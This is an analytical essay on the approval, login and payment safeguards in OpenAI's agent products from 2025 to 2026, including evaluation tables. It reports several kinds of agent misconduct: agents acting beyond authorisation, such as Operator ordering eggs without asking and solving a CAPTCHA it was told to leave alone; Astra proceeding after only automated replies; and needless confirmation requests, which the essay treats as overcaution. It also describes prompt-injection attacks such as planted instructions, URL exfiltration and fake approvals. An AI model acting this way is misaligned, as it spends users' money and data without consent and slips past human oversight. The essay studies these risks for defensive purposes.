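OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy under which the model asks for approval before actions such as "sending certain communications". The word "certain" implies that the agent may send others without approval. OpenAI did not specify which, but a message about being ten minutes late is probably one of them.

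The newer wording also appears to leave out some small changes to data. Operator had to ask before moving a file, which users can normally undo in seconds. It also asked before deleting the GitHub notifications, although Gmail keeps deleted emails for 30 days. Under a rule about actions that are hard to reverse, the agent might do both without asking. Users would face fewer tedious questions, with little risk if they notice mistakes in time.

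The misdated medication reminder in OpenAI's error study shows where that reasoning can fail. The cloud browser's rule may not require confirmation for a reminder, because a reminder is easy to correct and doesn't commit anyone to anything, yet OpenAI counted this one among its five more serious errors. The newer rule covers the food order, which involves a payment, and probably the misdirected email and the bulk label changes.

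As written, the default is therefore less strict for routine messages and small edits, though the model may still ask for confirmation in practice. OpenAI's help page is a summary for users, and the model's instructions may be more detailed.

OpenAI's wording is even weaker for Codex, its coding agent, which can also operate apps on a user's own computer. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex asks for permission before using an app and "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions. Codex did not replace Operator, so this is not a change to Operator's limit, but it shows that OpenAI does not promise the same confirmations for all its agents.

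A missed confirmation could also do more harm in the cloud browser than in ChatGPT agent. In July 2025, OpenAI listed watch mode as a protection for cases where ChatGPT agent failed to ask when it should have. A user supervising the agent on an email site had some chance of stopping it. The cloud browser has no watch mode, so its users may learn of an unconfirmed action only after the task is over.

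### Confirmation results in 2026

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, reported that the company now put the policy in the system message and trained the model to follow whatever policy appeared there, alongside a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions. According to OpenAI, this allowed it to update the policy rapidly if it found a problem. The change also let outside developers set their own policies.

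This makes it harder for outsiders to track changes to the rule. OpenAI can now make the agent ask for confirmation more or less often by editing a text, without training a new model, which would usually come with a system card.

OpenAI introduced an improved version of its confirmation test at the same time and ran it on earlier models too. It published further results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) the following month:

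| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

Because the test was new, these scores cannot be compared directly with those for Operator and ChatGPT agent. But the pattern is similar, with near-perfect scores for payments and important messages and consistently slightly lower scores for other actions. GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2 on general confirmations and slightly worse on high-stakes communications, where its score fell from 100% to 98%. OpenAI did not report the number of tasks, so this drop may be due to chance.

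OpenAI also began to look for unnecessary confirmation requests, which recall does not measure. The GPT-5.4 system card included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a set of tests for deceptive behaviour, after OpenAI had found the problem in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The tests show that OpenAI had come to treat excessive asking as a fault to monitor, whereas for Operator it had published only how often the model failed to ask. They used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so they do not establish how often a browser agent interrupts people needlessly.

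In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described the same arrangement for confirmations. It also warned that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had requested, although this remained rare.

With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI published results from tests of models with and without a confirmation policy. The tests used realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows the share of tests that ended badly for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the previous generation.

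| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For Sol, the policy prevented more than half of all unintended outcomes and about four in five unauthorised transactions. For Astra, it reduced unintended outcomes by only about an eighth, because the model made far fewer errors to begin with. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the model itself may now provide some of the protection the policy used to provide.

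The policy still reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions by more than a third. But with the policy in place, as it is by default for users, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of these tests. That is much worse than earlier models' near-perfect scores for financial transactions. The difference probably reflects the tests more than the models, since OpenAI designed the newer tasks to provoke mistakes. But the older scores did not show that an unauthorised purchase was practically impossible.

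OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots because they work for long periods and start some tasks unprompted. It also gave the policy higher priority among the model's instructions than in Codex. On a harder subset of the workplace tests, Astra had a severe unintended outcome 0.84% of the time when running as a dot, slightly less often than in Codex. This figure excludes less serious errors, so it does not show that dots were safer than the table's 3.0% suggests.

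The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined whether Astra waits for an answer before acting. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to results OpenAI published, Astra tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognized them as automated.

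These challenges were very different from ordering groceries, and Astra may have been less careful because it often considered that it might be in a simulation. Still, a test that checked only whether the agent asked for confirmation would have counted those cases as successes.

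## Approval rules set by users and developers

At Operator's launch, OpenAI set one confirmation rule for everyone. It has since let outside developers write their own rules for the agents they build, and it lets users of dots decide in advance what a dot may do on its own.

The rule still applies by default, and people who want the agent to check with them more often can ask it to. But the protection now depends on whoever writes the rule, who may not be the person harmed by a mistake. For example, if a travel company builds a booking agent, the company decides how often the agent asks for approval, but its customers pay if the agent books the wrong flight.

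### Operator's model in developers' hands

OpenAI first gave up some control on 11 March 2025, when it released Operator's model to selected developers through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Developers could edit the model's standing instructions and have it operate a whole computer, whereas Operator had worked only in a browser on OpenAI's servers.

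OpenAI added a list of the new risks to Operator's system card. The model was more likely to make mistakes outside a browser, and it completed only 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. Prompt injections could do more damage, since an agent on someone's own computer may have access to their files. Developers could also run the model at a scale suited to spam or fraud.

OpenAI had testers act as developers and try to get around the model's refusals, cause harmful mistakes outside the browser and find cases where the model failed to ask for confirmation. It concluded, without giving figures, that the existing safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse were still possible.

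OpenAI gave developers versions of two of Operator's safety checks, one for suspected prompt injections and one for sensitive websites. These checks could pause the task in Operator. OpenAI described the developer versions as providing "increased visibility and early warning", which suggests that they sent a warning to the developer's software and left the response up to the developer. OpenAI also supplied a ready-made isolated environment to run the model in and expanded its own monitoring for abuse.

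It said that "careful developer oversight remains essential", recommended human oversight for tasks outside the browser, and told developers to review the model's actions regularly. Watch mode made Operator users watch the agent, but OpenAI could not make developers do the same.

### Custom confirmation policies

A year later, OpenAI turned developers' freedom to edit instructions into an official feature. It wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, published in March 2026, that developers could now write their own confirmation policies, and so adjust the model's "safety behavior" to the amount of risk they were willing to accept.

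The feature that OpenAI described in the model's system card covers only when the model asks for confirmation while using a computer, which is narrower than the term "safety behavior" suggests. The developer writes the policy into the developer message, a set of instructions that accompanies the user's request. A company could tell the model to update an internal task list without asking, or to ask before every change to a patient's record.

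OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions still applies. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with its own rules above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. A developer should therefore be unable to switch off the confirmations that OpenAI requires. But the system card does not list the high-risk actions, so outsiders cannot tell how much developers can decide. It also has no separate score for how well the model follows a developer's policy.

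One customer quoted in the announcement tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites run by homeowners' associations and property tax offices. The model succeeded on the first attempt on 95% of them and within three attempts on all of them. Developers might want fewer confirmation requests for work like this, since nobody would want to approve each step on that many sites. A failed attempt does little harm if the model is only looking up a tax bill, but a confirmation would be worthwhile if it is paying the bill, because retrying after a failure could charge someone twice.

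The system card also mentions users as a third group who might set the rules. OpenAI wrote that it could now let them customise the policy, "for example, to make it stricter in some areas", but that it was not launching this yet. Less than seven months later, it launched dots with rules that users could set.

### What OpenAI advises developers to confirm

In its developer guide to computer use, OpenAI recommends asking the user for approval immediately before some actions and handing others over to the user entirely. For a few, OpenAI says the user's original request is enough if it explicitly allows the action. The table compares this advice with the rules for Operator.

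| Action | Operator, January 2025 | Advice to developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a purchase | Ask first | Ask first |
| Sending a message | Ask first | Ask first |
| Deleting data | Ask first | Ask first |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | User takes over | Ask first |
| Moving a file | Ask first | Original request can be enough |
| Logging in to a website | User takes over | Original request can be enough |

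The advice is as strict as Operator's rule on purchases, messages and deletions, but less strict on the other three actions. It is also clearer about routine messages than OpenAI's description of the cloud browser. An agent that follows it would ask the user before sending even a routine message, such as one telling a friend that the user is running ten minutes late.

OpenAI reserves the handover for two kinds of action: completing a password change and bypassing a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning that a connection is not secure.

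Much of the guide covers when the agent should ask for approval. The agent should do all the safe work first and ask just before the risky step, explaining what it is about to do and what could go wrong. It can ask about several actions at once if they are all clearly defined and about to happen. A user who wants three old reports deleted could therefore approve all three deletions together, but could not approve in advance any others the agent might later decide on.

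Personal information is an exception to the advice against asking for approval early. OpenAI counts typing a phone number into a form as sending it to the website, because a page can record what someone types before they press "submit". The agent should ask before typing it, unless the user has already approved that specific use.

Only the user's own instructions count as permission. If an email contains "the account holder has already approved this transfer", the agent should ignore the claim, even if the user pastes the email into the conversation. Without this rule, an attacker could get around any confirmation policy by planting a fake approval.

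These are recommendations, and OpenAI offers sample instructions for developers to adapt. It tells developers to keep a human in the loop for purchases, work in signed-in accounts and anything destructive or hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* repeats the advice for "high-impact actions". In 2025, the company had recommended oversight mainly where the model was unreliable. The newer advice depends on what the agent is about to do, so it still applies to a model that rarely makes mistakes. GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, above the 72.4% OpenAI reports for people.

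### Which websites the cloud browser may open

The cloud browser has three website settings. "Always ask" matches the default. Under "auto approve", ChatGPT asks only about addresses that seem unsafe. The third is "always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting, so someone who chooses "always allow" can still block their bank's site.

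Opening a web page can leak data because the address itself can carry information. A prompt injection could tell the agent to visit an attacker's website at an address that contains the user's phone number, and the attacker would receive the number as soon as the page loaded. OpenAI's developer guide counts visiting such an address as sending the data. The "always ask" setting gives the user a chance to notice the strange address, while "auto approve" relies on ChatGPT to detect it and "always allow" removes this check.

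The address check offers little protection against instructions planted on a permitted site. For example, a well-known review site has a safe address, but anyone can post a comment there with instructions for AI agents.

A user who chooses "always allow" no longer controls where ChatGPT goes, but must still approve bookings, payments and other consequential actions. OpenAI's help page describes no setting that turns this confirmation off.

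The cloud browser's default is stricter than Operator's because it requires the user's permission for each new website. OpenAI blocked Operator from certain sites, but Operator's system card describes no such permission step. Choosing "always allow" gives the cloud browser roughly the freedom Operator had, though without watch mode on sensitive sites.

### What a dot may do alone

With dots, OpenAI extended users' choices from websites to actions. On launch day, the company promised in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) to keep "important decisions in your hands". Users set goals for a dot and use a feature called Custom Rules to define what it can do on its own. OpenAI also described a separate check before a dot acts, in addition to the user's rules.

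A dot needs access to an app before any rule about its actions there matters. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) reported that his dot began with only its own cloud computer and asked for permission to use other tools as his tasks required them. To let it use one of his Macs, he had to give permission from that Mac, which he found inconvenient when he was away from it. This would also make it harder for someone who broke into his ChatGPT account to connect the dot to his other computers.

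A dot may read connected apps without being asked, and it looks through them for ways to help when its user has given it nothing to do. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, notes that it does this with read-only tools. It can find an unpaid invoice in a mailbox, for example, but it cannot use those tools to send a reminder.

OpenAI's examples suggest that it expects a dot to do the preparation alone and get the user's approval before acting. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, a dot notices that the price of a television its user bought has dropped by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy alone but starts a refund request only "once you approve". Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens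 up* that ChatGPT Wallet purchases also need approval.

In all three cases, the dot does the research and preparation, and the user approves the step that involves money. This is close to how Operator was supposed to work. OpenAI's example of a dot that helps to rearrange volunteers' shifts mentions no approval, although the volunteers would presumably receive messages about the changes. OpenAI may have left the approval out because the advertisement is short, or it may expect users to hand over such tasks completely.

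Two days after that announcement, Tom's Guide published Amanda Caswell's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, which recommended giving a dot instructions before using it. Caswell was happy for a dot to look for a cheaper internet deal but not to sign her up with a new provider. Operator's fixed rule would have set the same limit, but a dot's user can also choose a different one and has to think about what it should be.

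Reports differ on how often dots interrupt people. Voorhees, who had used his dot for a few days, wrote that its requests "felt natural" and did not annoy him. But in December OpenAI announced that dots had become less likely to ask for permission that users had already given, which implied that some had been asking twice. Voorhees was describing requests for access to new tools, which become rarer as the user connects more of them. His review did not cover repeated requests to approve similar actions, which would be a different problem.

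### Rules that one person sets for another

Companies can build workspace agents in ChatGPT for their staff to share. These agents can read from connected apps and take *write actions*, which change something in an app. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, write actions are set to "Always ask" by default. For some apps, this can be changed to "Never ask" or to a custom approval setting.

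OpenAI's examples of steps that might need approval are editing a spreadsheet, sending an email and adding a calendar event. Operator had to ask before doing any of these. A company can now remove the approval requirement for editing spreadsheets and keep it for sending emails.

The person who uses an agent may not be the one who chose its approval setting. An agent can also work through a shared account, which lets colleagues run it without logging in. An employee could then use that account to change a customer's record under a "Never ask" setting that someone else chose. OpenAI recommends limiting a shared account's access to what the agent needs and warns builders to use the approval settings for risky work. Administrators can restrict which tools and actions each group of staff may use.

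### Moving a meeting under each set of rules

To move a user's Thursday meeting with a colleague to Friday, a dot would have to email the colleague, wait for a reply and then change the calendar. This is a realistic task, since CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings among the tasks OpenAI named.

The table shows how many times the user must act after making the request. It assumes that the email and calendar belong to one online service, that the colleague agrees to Friday and that the cloud browser has its default settings. One dot asks before each change. The other has a standing rule that lets it arrange meetings without asking, assuming that OpenAI permits such a rule and that its separate check finds no problem.

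| What the user does | Operator | Cloud browser | Dot that asks | Dot with a standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the website or connects the app | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logs in to the website | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Sets the standing rule | – | – | – | 1 |
| Approves the email | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns when the colleague replies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves the calendar change | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
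| **Total the first time** | **4** | **3 to 5** | **3** | **2** |
| **Total the next time** | **3** | **1 to 3** | **2** | **0** |

The cloud browser's total depends on whether its confirmation rule covers a routine email or calendar change, which is unclear. The totals for the next time are for a user who is still signed in and has permanently allowed the website.

Using Operator took more work than the count suggests. Watch mode also required the user to stay on the page while Operator wrote the email. Operator could not wait there unattended for the colleague's reply, whereas a dot can notice the reply hours later and carry on.

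Even a dot that asks each time saves its user some effort while keeping both approvals. The standing rule saves two more actions each time, but it changes what the user is approving. Operator's user saw the finished email and could notice that it was addressed to the wrong Maria, whereas the dot's user approved a type of email, perhaps weeks earlier, and may not learn of the mistake until the wrong Maria points it out. If a calendar invitation contained planted instructions to send the user's schedule to a stranger, the rule might also remove the approval request that would have exposed the attack.

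A standing rule could still make users safer if it left them with few enough questions to read each one properly. Take again an agent that asks before 92% of its errors and a user who notices 70% of those, which prevents 64% of all errors. If the user then exempts a group of tasks that produces a quarter of all errors, the agent asks before only 69% of all errors. To prevent as many as before, the user would have to notice 93% of those instead of 70%, which is a large improvement to expect from having fewer questions to answer. The rule looks better if the exempted errors are mostly trivial, such as a meeting in the wrong room, and worse if they include emails that nobody can take back.

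## Logins

Many errands require an agent to log in to the user's account, such as finding out what the user pays for electricity before comparing tariffs on public pages. For its remote browsers, OpenAI moved from takeover mode to a ban on logins in July 2026, and then to a sign-in form that August.

### How takeover mode worked

If a user asked ChatGPT agent to find last month's electricity bill, the agent opened the supplier's website in its remote browser, stopped at the login page and prompted the user to take over the browser from a menu in the conversation. The user typed the username, password and any security code directly into the supplier's page, and the software took no screenshots during that time. When the user returned control, the screenshots resumed and the agent continued looking for the bill in the account. OpenAI warned that this last step sometimes failed, in which case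 the agent might have to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

Users did not have to wait for the agent to ask. OpenAI let them take control at any point.

In its launch post for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said the product did not collect passwords "because the model doesn't need it, and it's safer if it never sees it". A website normally checks a password only once, then gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to show that the user has already logged in. The agent works through the same browser, so it gets the same access as the user without needing the password.

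Keeping the password from the model is safer because a prompt injection could otherwise instruct it to type the password into an attacker's page. The password could also end up in OpenAI's records. OpenAI kept the agent's screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and then took up to 90 days to erase them. Some of its staff and service providers could view the screenshots for purposes such as investigating abuse. OpenAI therefore told users not to type passwords into the chat, where takeover mode could not protect them.

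Once the user ended takeover mode, the agent took screenshots of the account's pages, including the electricity bill, as it would of any other page.

### Secrecy, consent and control

A limit on logins can keep the password from the model and ensure that the agent enters an account only when the user has agreed. It can also give the user control over what the agent does there, so that an agent sent to read a bill does not change the tariff.

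An agent can follow one of these limits and still break another. Operator may never have seen Fowler's passwords, and may have used only the accounts he had logged in to for it, but it bought the eggs without asking him.

Takeover mode was designed mainly to keep what the user typed secret. It also ensured that the user consented to the first login, because the agent could not get in unless the user typed the password. Control over the agent's actions depended on the other limits, chiefly confirmations and, on some sites, supervision.

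Keeping the password secret from the agent is still useful, even if the agent has the session cookie. Someone who steals a password can try it on the victim's other accounts and use it until the victim changes it, whereas a cookie gives access to one website until the session ends. Many websites also ask for the current password before changing the account's password or email address, which would stop an agent that had only the cookie from changing either.

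### One login for many tasks

ChatGPT agent kept its cookies between sessions, so a user who logged in for one task might not have to log in again for the next. OpenAI described this as a convenience, "just like a regular browser". How long a login lasted depended on each website's cookie policy. Banks often log users out after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep them signed in for months.

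This weakened consent from the start. ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly. If a user scheduled a weekly check of an account that stayed signed in for 30 days, one login would cover five visits, and the user would type the password only ten or eleven times a year for 52 visits. If the website renewed the session at every visit, they might never have to type it again. They also wouldn't have to enter another security code, because websites usually ask for one only at login.

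The user had agreed to the schedule, so these visits were authorised. The greater danger was that an agent could use the session while working on something else. In February 2025, Willison described an attack in which Operator went to a Hacker News account, copied the private email address and leaked it. The attacker did not need the password because the account was still logged in.

A regular browser also keeps people signed in, but people do not usually obey instructions in a web page, as an agent might. For this reason, Willison recommended on Operator's launch day that users start a fresh session for each task, so that Operator could not reach accounts they had signed in to for earlier tasks. He later pointed out that users could delete the cookies by hand but would easily forget to.

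OpenAI let users delete all browsing data and log the agent out of every website with one click in the settings. By default, the agent kept this data for convenience, so users had to remember to delete it.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs protect the website, not the user's account. When a user solves one and returns the browser to an agent, the website still gets an automated visitor, though a person has vouched for it.

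Willison was amused that OpenAI tried to stop Operator from solving CAPTCHAs simply by telling it not to. The instruction apparently failed almost at once, since BGR's *Watch ChatGPT’s Operator AI agent solve a CAPTCHA like a human* (2025) reported the day after the launch that Operator had solved one itself.

This weakness applied differently to passwords. Although an agent that ignored the rule could click an "I'm not a robot" checkbox, it could not type a password that nobody had given it.

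When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might stop at a CAPTCHA and return the page for the user to look at. By late August, users could take over and solve the CAPTCHA. ChatGPT is supposed to ask the user to take over whenever it gets stuck, though OpenAI's current help page does not mention CAPTCHAs by name.

### Accounts already open in Atlas

Operator started without access to any account, and the user added accounts one at a time. In Atlas, the agent worked in the user's own browser and could use every website where the user was already signed in, so there was often no login page to stop at. The agent still did not need to see passwords, but the user's consent now covered all the signed-in accounts at once.

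OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies and logged in to an account only with the user's specific approval. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, this made it harder for an attacker who got past the company's safeguards to reach the user's data or "take actions as you". Willison had recommended a similar approach for Operator, but OpenAI built this one into the product.

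When OpenAI announced the end of Atlas, it let users export their cookies and passwords to the ChatGPT desktop app. It also kept a browser extension that lets ChatGPT carry out tasks in the user's own Chrome browser, and in August it added support for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

### The ban in July 2026

The cloud browser launched with a much stricter rule. OpenAI said the browser would not accept usernames or passwords, use autofill or password managers, or sign in to any website. The task ended when the browser reached a login page.

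OpenAI also stopped the cloud browser from using saved cookies to access accounts, which had weakened consent in 2025. The browser could still save cookies.

The ban completely protected the password and the account because the agent could not log in. It also ruled out many tasks people had given the older agents. For example, ChatGPT Work could check a courier's public tracking page but not the order history in a shop account.

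On its help page, OpenAI gave no reason for the ban. It described the restrictions as applying "at launch", which suggests that it meant the ban to be temporary. In the Atlas announcement on the same day, it also promised "account login support where available" for ChatGPT's browser.

### What changed on 25 August

The cloud browser now pauses at a supported login page and shows the user a secure sign-in form. Before the form appears, a separate review model checks the request and the destination of the login details for signs of phishing. The user can check the website's address, preview the form and inspect the live page. They then enter their username and password, plus a security code if the website requires one, and ChatGPT continues inside the account.

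According to OpenAI, the login details go directly to the remote browser, the model cannot see them and ChatGPT does not store them. This keeps them as private as they were in takeover mode. The user still has to trust OpenAI's systems, because the browser that receives the password does not run on the user's own device.

The phishing check goes further than the protections OpenAI described for Operator, which monitored the screen for suspicious content but did not separately review login requests. The check matters because the agent chooses which page to open. A planted link could lead it to a copy of the electricity company's website, and a user who trusts ChatGPT might fill in the form without checking the address. OpenAI gives no detection rate for the review model on its help page and advises users to check the address themselves.

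In July, the cloud browser could not use password managers. OpenAI said in its August release note that the browser now supported them "for simple, safe login". The cloud browser still cannot access passwords saved in the browser on the user's device.

Users can still take over the browser as a fallback. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after the change, the reviewer had to take over and needed several attempts to get past a CAPTCHA on Apple's affiliate dashboard. The agent then collected and analysed the data. The form worked for a site with a simple username and password.

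The reviewer could not get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac, some websites blocked the login, and the browser sometimes froze when he was supposed to take over. The feature worked better for him on an iPhone. These early results were consistent with OpenAI's statement that sign-in would work on "some websites".

OpenAI's current privacy promise is also more specific than the old one. OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. For the cloud browser, OpenAI tells users on its help page to enter their login details through a secure form, and promises that the model cannot see a username or password entered there. It makes no equivalent promise on that page about what a user types during a takeover. OpenAI may still protect that input, but a user who takes over to solve a CAPTCHA would be wise not to assume that a password typed on the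 same page is protected.

### Sessions that stay open

OpenAI brought back sign-in along with sessions that last beyond the task. The agent can use the account for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears the website's data.

In Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, Steffen Zahn argued that the cookie was the real remaining risk. It gives access to the account without the password or the security code, and it sits on a remote computer that keeps running when the user's laptop is closed. Zahn is right that hiding the password doesn't reduce this risk, but ChatGPT agent had also kept its cookies on a remote computer. August's change therefore restored a risk that OpenAI had removed only in July.

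The session is also shared across devices. After logging in on his iPhone, the MacStories reviewer could use the same accounts through ChatGPT on his Mac. Someone who broke into a user's ChatGPT account could therefore presumably send the agent into every website where it was still signed in. The user would have to notice the intrusion. Logging out of those websites on their own laptop would not normally log out the cloud browser, because it keeps separate sessions.

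To end a session, the user opens the cloud browser's settings and clears the cookies for one website or all of them. ChatGPT agent's one-click control logged it out of every website, but with the newer setting a user can sign the agent out of an insurance portal and keep it signed in to a news site.

OpenAI presented the August change as a way to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". Its examples included signing up for a utility plan, filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of blood tests through an insurance portal. It repeated its promises about website permissions and confirmations. It did not explain why logins had been too risky in July, if risk was the reason for the ban. The new form and review model may explain the change, since OpenAI introduced them with sign-in.

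The insurance example shows why control over the agent after it logs in can matter a great deal. Looking up a price changes nothing, so it would not normally require confirmation, but the same portal may show the user's medical claims. The agent may have to read some of them to find the price, no matter how carefully OpenAI protects the password.

### Access without typing a password

ChatGPT agent could also reach a user's accounts through connected apps. At launch, these connectors could read email or a calendar, but OpenAI said users would have to log in through the browser before the agent could take action on those sites. Logging in gave users another chance to decide whether the agent should be able to change anything.

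That is no longer always true. Since October 2026, for example, ChatGPT has been able to update events in a connected iCloud calendar without a login in the cloud browser. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app supports the task. Connected apps keep passwords away from the web pages the agent visits, but a user who connects one may now be agreeing to let ChatGPT change data as well as read it.

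Since 2 December, a dot has been able to log in to ordinary websites with a saved password once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says that with 1Password, a password manager, the model is not shown the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

Approving a saved login takes less effort than typing a password, so the user may give it less thought. It could still protect better against phishing, because password managers normally offer a login only on the website it belongs to, while a person may type it into a convincing copy of the site.

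The table shows how each product treats the three protections. For control, it lists only the main safeguards that still apply after login.

| Product | Password secrecy | Consent to enter | Control once inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | User types it without screenshots | At first login, then the session can last | Confirmations, plus supervision on sensitive sites |
| Atlas, logged in | Agent uses sessions that are already open | Covers all open accounts | Confirmations, plus supervision on sensitive sites |
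| Atlas, logged out | Agent starts without the user's sessions | Specific approval for an account | Confirmations, plus supervision on sensitive sites |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Browser accepts no passwords | Agent cannot enter | Not needed |
| Cloud browser since 25 August 2026 | User enters it in a form hidden from the model | At first login, then the session can last | Confirmations |
| Dots since 2 December 2026 | Hidden from the model with 1Password | Approval of a saved login, then the session can last | The user's rules and approvals |

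OpenAI has kept its protections for password secrecy throughout. The cloud browser's consent rules are now about as strict as ChatGPT agent's were in 2025. User control has weakened more, because the cloud browser has no watch mode.

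## Payments

OpenAI had users of Operator and ChatGPT agent take over the browser to type in their card details. Each agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before placing an order.

OpenAI has since relaxed the rule on card details much more than the rule on approving purchases. Users of its newest payment method, ChatGPT Wallet, enter their card details once instead of at each shop. They still approve every purchase, now with a check such as a fingerprint.

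### Shops that already had the card

If a user asked Operator to buy printer ink from a shop they had never used, it would fill the basket and hand control of the browser to the user at the payment page. The user would then type in the card number, on a page that normally also shows the total. Even if Operator was not going to ask for confirmation, it could not pay without the user, who had a chance to notice a wrong item or price.

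If the user had an account with a stored card on a shopping site, paying would take only a click. Operator would not need the user to take over the browser to enter a card number. In that case, on most shopping sites, the only remaining limit on the purchase was that Operator had to ask the user to confirm it.

Fowler's egg order seems to be an example. He learned of the $31.43 purchase only after Operator had made it, so he cannot have typed in a card number for it. The delivery service evidently had his card on file. Operator may never have seen the full number, since websites usually display only the last four digits, but it could still place the order.

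Users could also create this situation by accident. If they typed a card number during a takeover and left a "save this card" box ticked, they would not need to take over for the next payment. If the shop also kept them signed in, the agent could place another order without their help. In OpenAI's later tests, the agents requested confirmation before every financial transaction, but that protection still depended on the model doing so each time.

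### Instant Checkout

OpenAI's next payment product, Instant Checkout, did not use a browser agent. It launched on 29 September 2025 for sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, with merchants on the shopping platform Shopify to follow, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025). A shopper who found a product in a ChatGPT conversation could tap "Buy", confirm the delivery and payment details, and finish the order there.

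OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a shared standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, to send orders to sellers' systems. Fintech News reported that users confirmed each step and that payments used encrypted tokens, each valid only for a specific merchant and amount. A thief could not have used a stolen token at another shop or for a larger payment.

Instant Checkout did not relax the limits on Operator or ChatGPT agent, because the shopper chose the product and pressed the button to buy it. It did introduce paying with a token and approving the purchase inside ChatGPT, both of which OpenAI used again in Wallet.

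OpenAI soon moved away from it. By March 2026 the company had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI seems to have made the change more because of weak demand than safety. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a feature that had struggled, and The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says it "flopped".

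Some of the checkout system remained, and in June 2026 PayPal was still telling developers how a merchant's own app inside ChatGPT could trigger Instant Checkout. The payment company Checkout.com has a similar guide, *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*. In it, the customer reviews the total and presses "Pay", and ChatGPT collects the card details and exchanges them for a token.

### The cloud browser's payment ban

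When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, OpenAI did not let it complete payments. ChatGPT could find a flight or check whether a shop had an item in stock, but the task stopped if the website required payment. This was stricter than the rule for Operator, which could place an order once the user had supplied a card and approved the order.

The ban was gone by late August, less than two months later. Notebookcheck wrote then that users confirmed each booking and payment. OpenAI had just let the browser sign in to some websites, which complemented the end of the ban because many shops store card details in customers' accounts.

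OpenAI's current help page says that ChatGPT must confirm payments with the user in the chat. OpenAI also warns that some transaction steps may not work, so the user may have to complete the last one. Payments have therefore returned to roughly the rule that applied to Operator, with the same weakness that if a shop has a stored card, the main protection is the model's request for confirmation.

OpenAI's published protections for entering a new card are weaker than they were in 2025. The cloud browser has a secure form for passwords, but the help page doesn't describe one for card numbers and only warns users never to paste payment details into the conversation. Users therefore seem to have to take over the browser and type the number themselves, and OpenAI no longer promises that the agent takes no screenshots while they do. A cautious user could save the card with the shop beforehand in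 their own browser, but the agent would then need only a click to spend money there.

### How ChatGPT Wallet works

OpenAI introduced Wallet on 13 November 2026, having built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The launch reports by Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe the same sequence:

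1. The user adds a card to Wallet once.
2. The user's dot helps with a purchase on a business's website.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card that will pay.
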